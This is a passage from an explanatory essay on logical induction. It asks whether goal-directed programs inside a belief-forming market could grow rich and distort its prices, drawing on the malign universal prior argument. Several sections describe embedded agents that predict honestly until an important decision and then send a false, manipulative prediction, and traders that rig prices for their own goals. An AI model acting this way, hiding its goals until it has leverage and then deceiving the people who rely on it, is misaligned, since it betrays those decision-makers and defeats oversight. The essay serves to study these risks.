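# Can goal-directed programs take over a belief-forming market from within?

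## How do programs betting in a market produce beliefs?

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in 2016. The theory treats each probability as a price in a market where computer programs bet, and the prices count as good beliefs when no reasonably fast program can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. Any program that runs fast enough may take part, whatever its bets are meant to achieve. This raises the question of whether a program could earn money through accurate bets and then spend it to move prices for its own purposes.

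### Uncertainty about logical facts

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons a person may be unsure what a known program will output. The person may not know the program's input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, and can only find out by looking at the coin. Or they may know everything about the program but not have had time to work out what it does. The paper's example of the second kind is a program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. Calculation can settle this without any observation of the outside world, and until someone has done the calculation, roughly even odds seem sensible.

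Ordinary probability theory does not allow those even odds. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that B is true. A true mathematical sentence follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B. A reasoner who obeys the law must then be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated the digit. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

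The problem also comes up when a program must decide whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar program whose source code it can read, a case described in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026). A proof of what the other program will do may take too long to find, so the first program needs a degree of confidence in the meantime. Levine offers logical induction as one way to supply it.

### Shares, prices and proofs

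In the theory, each sentence φ in a formal language has an imaginary share that pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The share's price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is a number between 0 and 1 and is read as a probability, so a price of 0.75 means 75 percent. The prices are the beliefs of an imagined market maker, who has to buy and sell at those prices and loses money when the beliefs are bad.

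A slow procedure called the deductive process settles the bets by revealing proved sentences day by day. Formally, it is a growing sequence of finite sets D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ ⋯, where Dₙ contains every sentence revealed up to day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Prices are useful to the extent that they predict what this process will reveal before it does.

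Many bets stay open for a long time, and some never close because their sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings without waiting for a payout. They do this using worlds, which are assignments of "true" or "false" to all sentences. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the everyday logic of "and", "or" and "not". The test is deliberately weak so that a reasoner with limited time can apply it. A plausible world may count both "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" as true until the deductive process reveals enough to rule that out.

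Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for five dollars in all. The deductive process then reveals the sentence "φ or ψ". In every world that is still plausible, at least one of the two is true, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars. The trader is at least five dollars ahead, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved individually.

### Traders and the criterion

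A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day: a rule for how many shares to buy or sell, given past prices and the new ones. A strategy for day n has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁ · (φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ · (φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)),

where ξ₁ is the number of shares of φ₁ that the trader buys (a negative number means a sale) and each bracket stands for one share minus its price. The quantities ξ may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price cannot flip a large purchase into a large sale.

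The continuity rule deals with sentences about the market itself, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If a trader bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above, the market would have no price at which to settle. If the trader's demand has to change continuously with the price, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there.

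A trader can profit without estimating how likely any particular sentence is to be true. For example, a simple program can compare the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. It profits from any gap without containing any information about what φ means. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as a main difference from older methods of pooling expert forecasts, in which each expert has to predict the data, whereas a trader only has to find a flaw in the pooled prices.

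The theory admits every trader that runs in polynomial time, which means that the time it needs to produce its strategy for day n stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. To say when such a trader beats the market, write W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the value, in world W, of everything the trader has bought and sold by day n, cash included. Collect these values into one set:

S(T) = { W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }.

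The trader exploits the market if S(T) has a lower bound and no upper bound, meaning that its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. A gain counts if it appears in at least one plausible world, so the trader never has to collect it in cash.

The logical induction criterion is then one line. A market P satisfies it, relative to a deductive process D, if no polynomial-time trader exploits P. In symbols, for every polynomial-time trader T,

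inf S(T) = −∞ or sup S(T) < ∞.

A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets this condition.

A market would fail the logical induction criterion if it kept the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. Suppose a trader buys one share every day. Before the deductive process reveals the sentence, the trader could lose all the money it has paid so far in some plausible world. Afterward, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, having risked only a fixed sum.

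Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. They do this by giving an algorithm that searches each day for prices at which a weighted mixture of traders can gain almost nothing.

### How a price absorbs a pattern

Another example shows how the bets carry knowledge into the prices. It uses a program that takes longer to run as its input grows and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. No general proof of this exists, but it can be proved for any single input by running the program and checking the output.

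Suppose the sentence "on input 500, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" costs 70 cents on day 500, and the deductive process will not reach the answer until day one million. A trader whose code contains the pattern buys one share and waits. On day one million, the share becomes worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains 30 cents. It then looks for the next sentence of the same form that is underpriced on the day matching its input number, and does the same. Since it holds only one unsettled share at a time, it never risks more than a dollar.

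Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n fell below 99 cents infinitely often. The trader would gain at least a cent each time, so its total gains would grow without bound and it would exploit the market. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so after some day every sentence in the sequence must cost at least 99 cents on its own day. The same argument works for 99.9 cents or any other price below a dollar. The trader then has nothing left to buy cheaply, because the prices already reflect the information it was using. This holds however far behind the deductive process falls.

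Something similar happens when the only pattern is a frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that the digits are far too hard to compute by the day the market prices them. If the price of "this digit is a 7" were always 50 cents on that day, a trader that sold a share each time would make about 40 cents per share on average, since about one such digit in ten is a 7. Assuming that no fast method predicts these digits better than chance, the price on that day approaches 10 cents over successive digits. Each price moves to $0 or $1 later, when the digit is computed.

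### What the criterion guarantees, and when

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, often by showing that if a property failed, some trader could get rich from the failure. For example, the price of each sentence converges, because if it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. The limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution in which theorems have probability 1, disprovable sentences have probability 0, and sentences with neither a proof nor a disproof fall strictly in between. Prices are also calibrated in the long run. Among decidable sentences priced near 80 cents, about 80 percent turn out to be true, provided that this frequency converges. For any sequence of theorems that a fast program can list, prices approach a dollar before the theorems are proved, as in the example above. A logical inductor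 also eventually assigns accurate probabilities to sentences about its own current prices.

These are facts about infinite sequences, though, and the argument that prices reach 99 cents "after some day" doesn't indicate which day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, lists "poor convergence bounds" among the theory's clear drawbacks.

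A stronger negative result in the 2016 paper is that no computable function can give, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar. Such a function would make it possible to test whether any given sentence has a proof by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a day, past the function's deadline for some margin, when the price is still outside that margin. The first search ends if the sentence is provable, and the second ends if it isn't, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than a dollar. But no algorithm can decide provability in general for a theory strong enough to describe computer programs, so no such function exists.

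The criterion also allows any finite run of bad prices. If someone replaced the prices of the first million days with nonsense, the whole sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a finite amount over a finite number of days. The criterion alone therefore does not guarantee a good price to someone who consults the market on one particular day.

### Three claims about goal-directed traders

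The criterion limits how much traders can win but not their reasons for betting. An honest trader bets only according to how its forecast of what will prove true compares with the current price. The program that bought a share at 70 cents and waited is an honest trader. A goal-directed trader bases its bets on the effect they will have on prices, or on the world through prices, and profit is a means to that effect.

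Both definitions concern what determines the size of a bet, and neither requires a trader to have feelings or a humanlike mind. Suppose an engineer will approve a bridge if the market assigns a probability of at least 95 percent to the sentence "the stress calculation for this design comes out below the limit". In a second market, everything is the same except that the engineer ignores the price. An honest trader makes the same bets in both markets, but a goal-directed trader that can tell them apart may bet differently, because the price affects the engineer's decision only in the first.

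The definitions do not cover every program. The trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 fits neither, because it bets on later prices rather than on truth but uses prices only to make a profit. The two sorts of trader may also look the same from outside. A goal-directed trader that needs money before it can pursue its goal may make the same trades as an honest one while it saves up.

The post *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes a similar situation without a market. In the title, "daemon" means an optimising process that arises inside another one and pursues a different goal. In the post's example, an agent wants a rocket that will go to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design. The civilisation may have good reason to supply a rocket that does reach Neptune, but the design may still subtly serve the civilisation's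 values over the agent's. The case of the traders is worth taking seriously because good advice can also serve the adviser's own goals. A related argument concerns the universal prior, a weighting of all computable predictors that favours short programs.

The worry that goal-directed programs could take over a logical inductor consists of three claims. The existence claim is that some of the polynomial-time traders are goal-directed. The wealth claim is that some of these traders gain enough wealth to make bets that move prices. The influence claim is that their wealth then distorts beliefs that someone acts on.

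The market could contain goal-directed programs without their becoming wealthy. A class that contains every fast program includes many bad forecasters, and a goal-directed trader that forecasts badly loses its stake like any other. Even one that forecasts well may earn little if honest traders with the same knowledge bet first, because a program can't profit from a pattern that the price already reflects.

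Wealth could likewise fail to bring influence. Suppose a rich trader wants the price of a true sentence to be 60 cents when honest bets would put it near a dollar. To hold the price down, it has to keep selling shares at 60 cents and pay out a dollar on each when the sentence is proved, losing 40 cents a share. It may run out of money before the distortion matters to anyone, or it may succeed only on sentences whose prices nobody consults.

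Some proposed agents use a logical inductor's beliefs to choose their actions. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes one that outputs either 5 or 10 and receives that number as its payoff. The logical induction criterion does not ensure that this agent comes to output 10. If the agent outputs 5, the market never gets evidence of what 10 would have paid, so it may never correct a mistaken price for that choice.

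## Do the allowed traders include programs with goals of their own?

The existence claim is that some polynomial-time traders are goal-directed. Its precedent is an argument about Solomonoff induction, an older theory of ideal prediction based on the universal prior. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior may be malign, because agents inside its hypotheses could shape its predictions for their own ends. Mark Xu gave a more detailed version of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some of its steps are easier to carry out in a market of traders, while others are harder or no longer serve a purpose.

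### Predicting with every program at once

The universal prior gives a probability to every finite string of 0s and 1s. Each program p that prints such strings without any input has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string x is the combined weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

Someone predicting the bit after 0101 compares M(01010) with M(01011). Programs whose output doesn't start with 0101 no longer count, and the rest contribute according to their weight. Running time doesn't affect weight, so a program that takes billions of years counts as much as a fast one of the same length.

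*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes two difficulties with this prior. No scientist or AI system can compute it, and a program's length depends on which universal machine runs it, much as a text's length depends on the language it is written in. Switching machines changes the weights by at most a constant factor, but the factor can be large.

The shortest program for a task may also do it in a strange way. Xu imagines a version of Python in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quoted text. Python has a command that runs quoted text as code. For almost any task, the shortest program in the new language would therefore be an ordinary Python program in quotation marks, with that command in front. If the new language had safety features that Python lacked, this program would bypass them.

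### How agents could shape the predictions

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor, who helped develop logical induction, imagines people who want to know what a person in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. They give the universal prior a sensor's record and act on its prediction of the next bits.

Many programs fit the sensor's record. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out what the sensor records. The second program may be shorter, because the starting conditions of a universe can be simpler than those of a room and a person. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and pass on what they find. If the laws of that universe are very simple, the third program may be the shortest.

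Xu argues that programs of this third kind are plausible because very short programs can contain rich worlds. An example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule about their neighbours. If such a world runs for long enough, evolution may produce agents with preferences, who then spread. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that their world has a noticeable weight in the universal prior. They can look for simple ways of reading a string out of their world, such as sampling one cell at regular intervals, and take control of the places where the string would be read.

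The agents would then simulate other worlds to find where someone relies on the universal prior for an important decision. They would send out correct predictions of the data in those worlds to keep their program among those that fit the record. When the important decision came, they could send a false prediction that served their own goals. In the sealed-room example, this might be a manipulative message that the people outside mistake for the person's work.

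Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and later switches need not be longer than one that never switches. The program specifies only a simple world, and the agents in it choose to predict well for as long as that helps them, so the switch doesn't have to be written into the program.

### The anthropic update

The agents gain nothing from good predictions in worlds where nobody uses the universal prior, so they can ignore those worlds and concentrate on the ones where their predictions have an effect. This is called the anthropic update. Taylor points out that Solomonoff induction can't make this update on its own, because it includes every program that fits the data, without assuming that the data will be fed to a predictor.

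A rough calculation shows when the update would put the agents ahead. Suppose an honest program needs L bits to specify the right data. The agents' program needs a further a bits for their own world and its output channel, but saves b bits because the agents ignore data that doesn't matter to them. Each time they rule out half of the possibilities, they save one bit. Their program outweighs the honest one if

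a + L − b < L, which means b > a.

Xu estimates that it takes about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to specify the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading a cell. Xu also guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these guesses imply a saving of only 30 to 40 bits, so on these figures alone the agents would fall well short of making up the 128 bits.

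The rest of the savings would have to come from location. Almost any place in a universe could serve as the source of a string, but few places contain a sensor connected to a decision-maker. Singling out one of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe takes about 266 bits, so the possible savings are large. But there might also be shortcuts to the sensor that an honest program could use. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth reduces the dispute to a similar comparison, between the complexity of the other world's physics and the complexity of specifying one particular predictor in ours, and finds it unclear which is larger.

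Only the difference in length between a goal-directed program and an honest one affects their relative weight. Xu also notes that the data before an important decision would contain perhaps a million bytes of information, which makes 16 bytes look negligible, but both programs have to account for those million bytes.

### Any agent program with a time limit is a trader

The traders in a market are programs, and some programs are agents, so agents don't have to arise inside a simulated world as they do in the universal prior. A wrapper can turn any program into a polynomial-time trader by running it for n³ steps on day n. If the program has printed a valid trading rule by then, the wrapper submits the rule. Otherwise, it makes no trade.

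A simple goal-directed trader could list n possible trading rules on day n, use a built-in model of the market to estimate how each rule would change the price of some chosen sentence, and submit the rule with the most favourable estimate. If the model runs in polynomial time, so does the trader. It meets the definition of a goal-directed trader because its bets depend on their expected effect on a price. Traders don't have to be competent to be allowed, so the allowed traders include goal-directed ones even if the model is poor. This argument needs no assumptions about alien civilisations.

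A trader can also simulate a world. A Game of Life pattern that starts in an 8-by-8 square spreads by at most one cell in each direction per generation. Running it for n generations takes roughly 4n³ cell updates when n is large, so a trader can do this on day n. But the time limit delays any agents that evolve in the simulation. If a civilisation takes 10^30 generations to arise, it can't affect this trader's trades before day 10^30. A trader that runs n² generations on day n would reach that generation on day 10^15. Such delays don't affect whether a market satisfies the logical induction criterion, but they matter to anyone who consults the market earlier.

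Agents may not need to simulate a world to reason about it. Taylor argues that a program can use abstract reasoning to estimate how likely it is that aliens control some data, and that such a program can be both short and fast. A reader of the post objected that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what they would send. This objection is less serious for a trader, because a trader can pursue a goal written into its own code and doesn't need to discover anyone else's.

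### What a trader can know

A trader can respond to the market's prices directly, whereas agents inside the universal prior have to work out how the predictor behaves from within their own world. Strictly, the program that writes the trading rule receives only the day number, and the market supplies the prices when it applies the rule. But the rule itself can do a good deal of reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues allow rules that combine past and current prices by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers and a form of division that never divides by zero. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", then 1 − x works as "not" and x · y works as "and". A rule can therefore carry out any chain of logical steps that the program has time to write down.

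A trader can run the deductive process itself, since the process doesn't send its proofs to the traders. One of the traders that Garrabrant and colleagues construct does this to keep track of its open bets. On day n, it checks whether the proofs from an earlier day settle a sentence, spending up to n steps on each check. It treats the sentence as open until a check succeeds. The trader eventually detects every settled sentence, though possibly long after the deductive process settles it.

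A program can also contain any finite list of facts. The market includes all polynomial-time traders, so some of them contain a description of the engineer who will approve a bridge if a certain price reaches 95 cents. Agents in the universal prior have to search for the places where someone uses the predictions, but at least one trader in the market starts with that information, although longer programs may begin with less money.

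A market that prices only mathematical sentences gives traders little evidence about who reads the prices, so a trader without such a list could have trouble finding out. Traders would have more evidence if the market also made predictions about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the basic sentences could describe the bits of a webcam image, with the deductive process revealing each bit after it arrives. Trading rules could then get information about the outside world from the prices of those sentences.

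### What a trader can do

Agents in a simulated world have to guess which features of that world the output depends on. An agent written directly as a trader doesn't have to guess, because its output is a trading rule that the market applies.

The rule has to vary continuously with prices, but this leaves plenty of room for deliberate distortion. Suppose a trader wants to keep the price of φ at 95 cents or more. It can submit a rule to buy

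1000 · max(0, 0.95 − Pₙ(φ))

shares, which means ten shares at 94 cents and none at 95 cents or above. If this is too gentle, the trader can replace 1000 with a larger number. Continuity also places no limit on how the rule changes from one day to the next. A trader may submit honest bets for a million days and then use a completely different rule.

The objection about switching applies here in a modified form. A trader whose code includes the date of the switch is longer than an otherwise identical one that stays honest. A planner that weighs the effects of its bets needs no date, because the same code produces honest bets while the planner is saving money and distorting bets later. But the planner still needs code for its planning and its goal, which an honest trader can do without.

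A trader that makes a losing bet loses only the money it put at risk, whereas a program in the universal prior that prints one wrong bit drops out for good, so its agents have only one chance to deceive. A trader can also stay out of the market when it knows nothing useful, while a program in the prior has to predict every bit. A goal-directed trader could therefore earn money from a single narrow pattern, spend some of it on distorting prices, and then return to the pattern, provided that prices still leave a profit there.

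### What the market inherits from the universal prior

A theorem connects the two systems. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂, … to the market's language, about which the axioms say nothing. These can stand for a series of unknown bits. For a finite string σ, let P∞(σ) be the price that the sentence "the series begins with σ" approaches in the limit. There is then a positive constant C such that, for every σ,

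P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ).

Mathematicians express this by saying that the market's limiting prices dominate M. (Here M is a universal semimeasure, the standard form of the universal prior, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing.)

The proof uses a trader that computes better and better estimates of M from below. For a chosen number k, it buys shares in a string when the price is less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of its estimate, and it spends at most a dollar in total. Under M, each dollar spent this way pays out at least 2(k + 1) dollars on average. If no constant C worked, the trader would find enough cheap shares to bring its average payout to at least k + 1 dollars. Some series of bits must pay at least the average, so the trader could gain k dollars while risking one. A mixture of such traders for larger and larger k would exploit the market, which is impossible.

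The trader in this proof is honest, since it only compares a forecast with a price. But its forecast adds up the outputs of all programs, including any that contain simulated worlds with agents. If those agents send false predictions, the errors become part of the forecast. Agents inside the universal prior could therefore somewhat affect prices even if no goal-directed trader ever became rich.

The theorem doesn't show that this effect is large. Suppose the market has seen a string x, and M gives the next bit b a probability of M(b | x). The theorem then implies only that

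P∞(b | x) ≥ C · M(b | x) · M(x) / P∞(x).

Suppose, for illustration, that C is one thousandth and agents have pushed M(b | x) up to 90 percent. If the market and M gave x the same probability, the market only has to give b a probability of at least 0.09 percent. If other traders had made x a hundred times more probable in the market than in M, that minimum would be a hundred times smaller. So a market can dominate the universal prior and still make very different predictions.

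The inequality also concerns limiting prices, which nobody sees on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prior M does not dominate the market in return. For example, the market gives positive probability to the set of all consistent ways of completing the axioms of arithmetic, while M gives that set probability zero. The balance between honest and malign influences may therefore differ between the two systems.

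### Can agents reason about a system that contains them?

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The universal prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a program can't compute it or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a computable approximation, but someone would still have to show that agents who plan around the approximation can steer the prior itself.

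Self-simulation causes a further problem. An approximation that resembles the universal prior has to run many programs, possibly including the one that contains the agents. If it does, agents who simulate someone using the approximation also simulate their own world inside that person's. The inner copy runs more slowly than the original, so by the time it reaches the moment when someone reads the agents' output, that moment may be far in the agents' past.

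One reply is that agents can reason about a process without running it. For example, an adviser on a government panel can guess how officials choose whom to trust and act on that guess without simulating the whole government. This makes some influence plausible, but it doesn't show that the agents could predict a distant decision accurately enough to know when to make a false prediction.

The uncomputability objection doesn't apply to logical induction, because the prices are computable and a trader can contain the full code of the market it trades in. The self-simulation problem remains, however, and no trader can get around it completely. If a polynomial-time program could compute each day's prices in advance, it could trade in the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". It would buy a share if the price was going to be below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. Either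 way, it would gain at least 50 cents when the deductive process settled the sentence. The continuity rule wouldn't prevent this, because the program would fix its order before the market applied it. The program would exploit the market by waiting for each bet to close before making the next. No polynomial-time program can exploit a logical inductor, so none can compute all of its prices in advance.

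A goal-directed trader can manage without this ability. Its rule responds to past and current prices, so it can learn from them how the market reacts to its trades. It still has to forecast how people will act on a price, but the adviser faces a similar problem and can often make a reasonable guess.

### Would agents make up much of the total?

Agents might exist in the universal prior but have too little weight to matter. One argument for this is that the machine simulating them computes their world on its work tapes but writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which they can't read. Suppose the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". Even if the agents know everything about their world's physics, they can't tell from anything in it which of the 3^80 (more than 10^38) possible ways of producing the output is the real one.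 They may also suspect that their simulation will stop if its output is wrong, which would make changing nothing the safest policy.

Xu reports that Christiano answered a related objection by arguing that honest programs have the same problem. A program that predicts a particular person's typing also has to read its output from an unusual place at an unusual time. The agents' program only needs to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well. This answers the charge that the agents' output channel is too complicated, but it is less convincing about whether the agents could find the channel, because an honest program can use a channel that nobody inside it knows about.

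Neither point does much to protect a market, because a trader written as an agent can include an exact description of its output format, and it still exists after a bad bet.

A stronger argument against the agents is that a program without goals could also make the anthropic update, by giving more weight to data that feeds important decisions, and would not later deceive anyone. Defenders of the malign prior argument reply that describing the prior inside one of its own programs takes many bits, perhaps more than describing a simple world where agents evolve. Critics answer that the agents need a description of the prior as well, and nobody has calculated which program would be shorter.

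In a market, how much the update helps depends on what the sentences are about. It doesn't help a trader forecast the 87,653rd digit of pi, which is the same in every world and doesn't depend on who asks, but it could still help a goal-directed trader choose which prices to distort. If the market predicts sensor data, the update might improve forecasts. The class also contains honest traders that could make the same update, so the update alone doesn't give the goal-directed ones an advantage.

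Agents with different goals might also cancel each other out. If as many want a prediction to go up as want it to go down, interfering may not be worthwhile for any of them. Xu replies that the simplest world could have most of the weight, or that different agents could care about different decisions. Even a hundred equally powerful civilisations could each have a 1 percent chance of interfering, so that usually at most a few act at once. In a market, opposing trades in the same sentence offset each other directly, but this protects a price only if the opposing traders have similar amounts of money and care about the same sentence.

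### Can a reasoner's own beliefs be an attack on it?

Wyeth was originally sceptical for a more basic reason. If the universal prior is the right way to form beliefs, and it gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose creators will interfere, then a reasoner should take that possibility seriously. The prediction would be a justified belief rather than an attack.

Conversations with other researchers partly changed Wyeth's mind. Wyeth now thinks Solomonoff induction leaves out the fact, known to any real reasoner, that it is running on a computer inside the world it is trying to predict. Under the universal prior, a string is as likely to come from the inside of a star as from a sensor attached to a predictor, apart from differences in complexity. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers gets credit for explaining why the data comes from such a sensor.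 A reasoner that took its own existence for granted would give the hypothesis less credit. The high probability of a simulation could then result from a flaw in the prior that agents could exploit.

Wyeth still doubts that the universal prior is malign in practice. The simulators would have to meet many conditions, and their hypothesis would lose weight whenever an expected intervention didn't happen. But this loss could be slow, so the hypothesis might affect predictions for years.

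Logical inductors don't have quite the same flaw, because they learn to predict their own current prices. But nobody has shown that this leads them to treat sensor data as Wyeth thinks a reasoner should.

For many sentences, a market also has a clearer standard for what counts as a distortion. If a trader holds down the price of a sentence that is later proved, the price was a poor forecast, whatever the trader's reasons. Wyeth's original objection has more force for sentences that the deductive process never settles, because a goal-directed trader's price and an honest trader's price may both be consistent with everything the market ever learns.

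## How does a trader gain wealth, and how much influence does wealth buy?

The wealth claim is that some goal-directed traders grow rich enough to move prices. The logical induction criterion can't settle this because it has no rule about how much money each trader has. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that logical inductors exist does have such rules. In it, MarketMaker sets prices, Budgeter limits each trader's losses, and TradingFirm combines all the traders into one.

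### Prices that leave almost nothing to win

MarketMaker receives a single trading rule and calculates what it would order at any prices before setting the day's prices. Suppose the rule combines two traders' orders for shares of a sentence φ. At price P, the first buys 100 · (0.9 − P) shares and the second buys 300 · (0.5 − P). Together they order 240 − 400P shares, which is zero when P = 0.6, so MarketMaker sets the price at 60 cents. The first trader then buys 30 shares and the second sells 30, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

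A full trading rule covers many sentences, and its order for each may depend on the prices of all the others. To show that suitable prices still exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, any continuous map of a solid cube into itself leaves at least one point in place. The cube here consists of all possible price lists, with one price between 0 and 1 for each sentence. The map raises the price of whatever the rule buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells:

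new P(φ) = max(0, min(1, P(φ) + shares of φ ordered)).

At a fixed point of the map, the trading rule buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so its trades can't make money in any world. The fixed-point theorem requires the map to be continuous, and the continuity rule for traders ensures that it is.

The exact point may involve prices that no computer can write out in full, so MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds one with

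W(Tₙ) ≤ 2^(−n) for every world W.

Each check is finite, because only the truth values of the sentences in the rule matter. The rule can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, so its total gain stays below a dollar.

### How a budget limits a trader

This limit applies only to the combined rule. One trader could still win without limit if another lost without limit, because the two would cancel out in the total. Budgeter prevents this by capping losses. For a trader T with budget b, it replaces the day's order Tₙ with

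Bₙ = Tₙ · min [ 1 / max(1, −W(Tₙ) / (b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁))) ],

where the minimum is over all worlds W that are plausible on day n. The sum b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁) is the trader's wealth in W, and −W(Tₙ) is the amount that today's order would lose there. Suppose a trader with a budget of $10 has already lost $6 in some plausible world, and its new order would lose another $8 in the same world. The loss is twice the remaining $4, so Budgeter halves the order. If an order can't lose more than the trader's wealth in any plausible world, it goes through unchanged.

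Under a second rule, Budgeter permanently cancels all of a trader's orders from the day after its original, unreduced orders have lost b or more in some world that was plausible at the time. In the example, the original orders lost $14 against a budget of $10, so the trader's half-sized order is its last. The trader stays out of the market even if a later proof rules out the world in which it lost the money.

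A trader's wealth can differ between plausible worlds. If a trader with $10 buys ten shares of φ at 60 cents, it has $14 in worlds where φ is true and $4 in worlds where φ is false. Until the deductive process rules out the worlds where φ is false, the trader can risk only $4 on an unrelated sentence. But if the price of φ rises to 90 cents before φ is proved, the trader can sell its shares and have $13 in every world. A goal-directed trader can therefore make money by predicting later prices as well as proofs.

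### Starting wealth

TradingFirm uses a list that contains every polynomial-time trader at least once. Each entry pairs a program with a polynomial time limit, and the k-th entry joins the market on day k. It joins as a series of copies with budgets of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on. TradingFirm multiplies each copy's orders by a weight and adds them up:

Fₙ = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · Bₙ(k, b),

where k runs from 1 to n, b runs over all positive whole numbers, and Bₙ(k, b) is the order that Budgeter allows to entry k with budget b. The sum over b looks infinite, but above some budget Budgeter no longer changes the orders, so TradingFirm can treat all the larger copies as one.

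A copy with budget b can lose at most b · 2^(−k−b) dollars after weighting. Over all budgets, entry k can lose at most

2^(−k) · (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2^(1−k) dollars.

The first entry starts with a dollar, the second with 50 cents and the twentieth with about two millionths of a dollar. All the entries together start with two dollars.

A reckless program can't escape its losses by having copies with very large budgets. If its original orders lose $20 in some plausible world, every copy with a budget of $20 or less has to stop. The remaining copies started with only about one hundred-thousandth of the program's wealth.

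On each day n of the full algorithm, TradingFirm builds its combined rule Fₙ from past prices, and MarketMaker then sets prices at which Fₙ can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars.

### The most that one trader can win

These rules limit the gains of every copy. Take any world that is plausible on day n. In that world, the combined rule has gained less than a dollar. The other copies have together lost at most two dollars after weighting, because that is all they had. The weighted gain of the copy in question is therefore less than 1 + 2 = 3 dollars, and dividing by its weight gives

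gain of entry k with budget b < 3 · 2^(k+b).

For the twentieth entry with a budget of one dollar, the limit is about $6.3 million in unweighted money. If a polynomial-time trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have no such limit. Every copy has a limit, so no such trader can exploit the market, and the prices form a logical inductor.

The argument bounds each trader's wealth, but it doesn't stop one trader from holding most of the money. Total weighted wealth starts at two dollars and can never reach three. To end up with two dollars, the twentieth entry would have to multiply its starting wealth by about a million, which the bound allows. The traders can also lose money to MarketMaker, for example by paying a dollar for a share that later proves worthless. The total may then shrink, so a trader's fraction of it may grow even if that trader gains nothing.

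Budgeter never enlarges an order, so a trader's influence depends on how much it bets as well as how much it owns. The honest trader that bought one underpriced share at a time never risks more than a dollar, however much it has won. The traders that could become dominant are the others on the list that use the same pattern but raise their stakes as they win.

### A market where wealth works like a probability

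The traders that become dominant are easier to identify when all traders choose their stakes by the same formula. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses such a market, in which traders bet on a series of yes-or-no events and each bet settles before the next one opens. A trader that bets everything on each favourable event maximises its expected profit, but a single loss ruins it. One that always bets the same small sum survives, but its wealth doesn't compound. The Kelly rule avoids both problems by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If a trader's forecast p is above the price m, it bets a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on "yes". If p is below m, it bets a fraction (m − p)/m on "no".

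Let wᵢ be trader i's share of all the wealth and pᵢ its forecast. Purchases and sales then balance at the price

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …,

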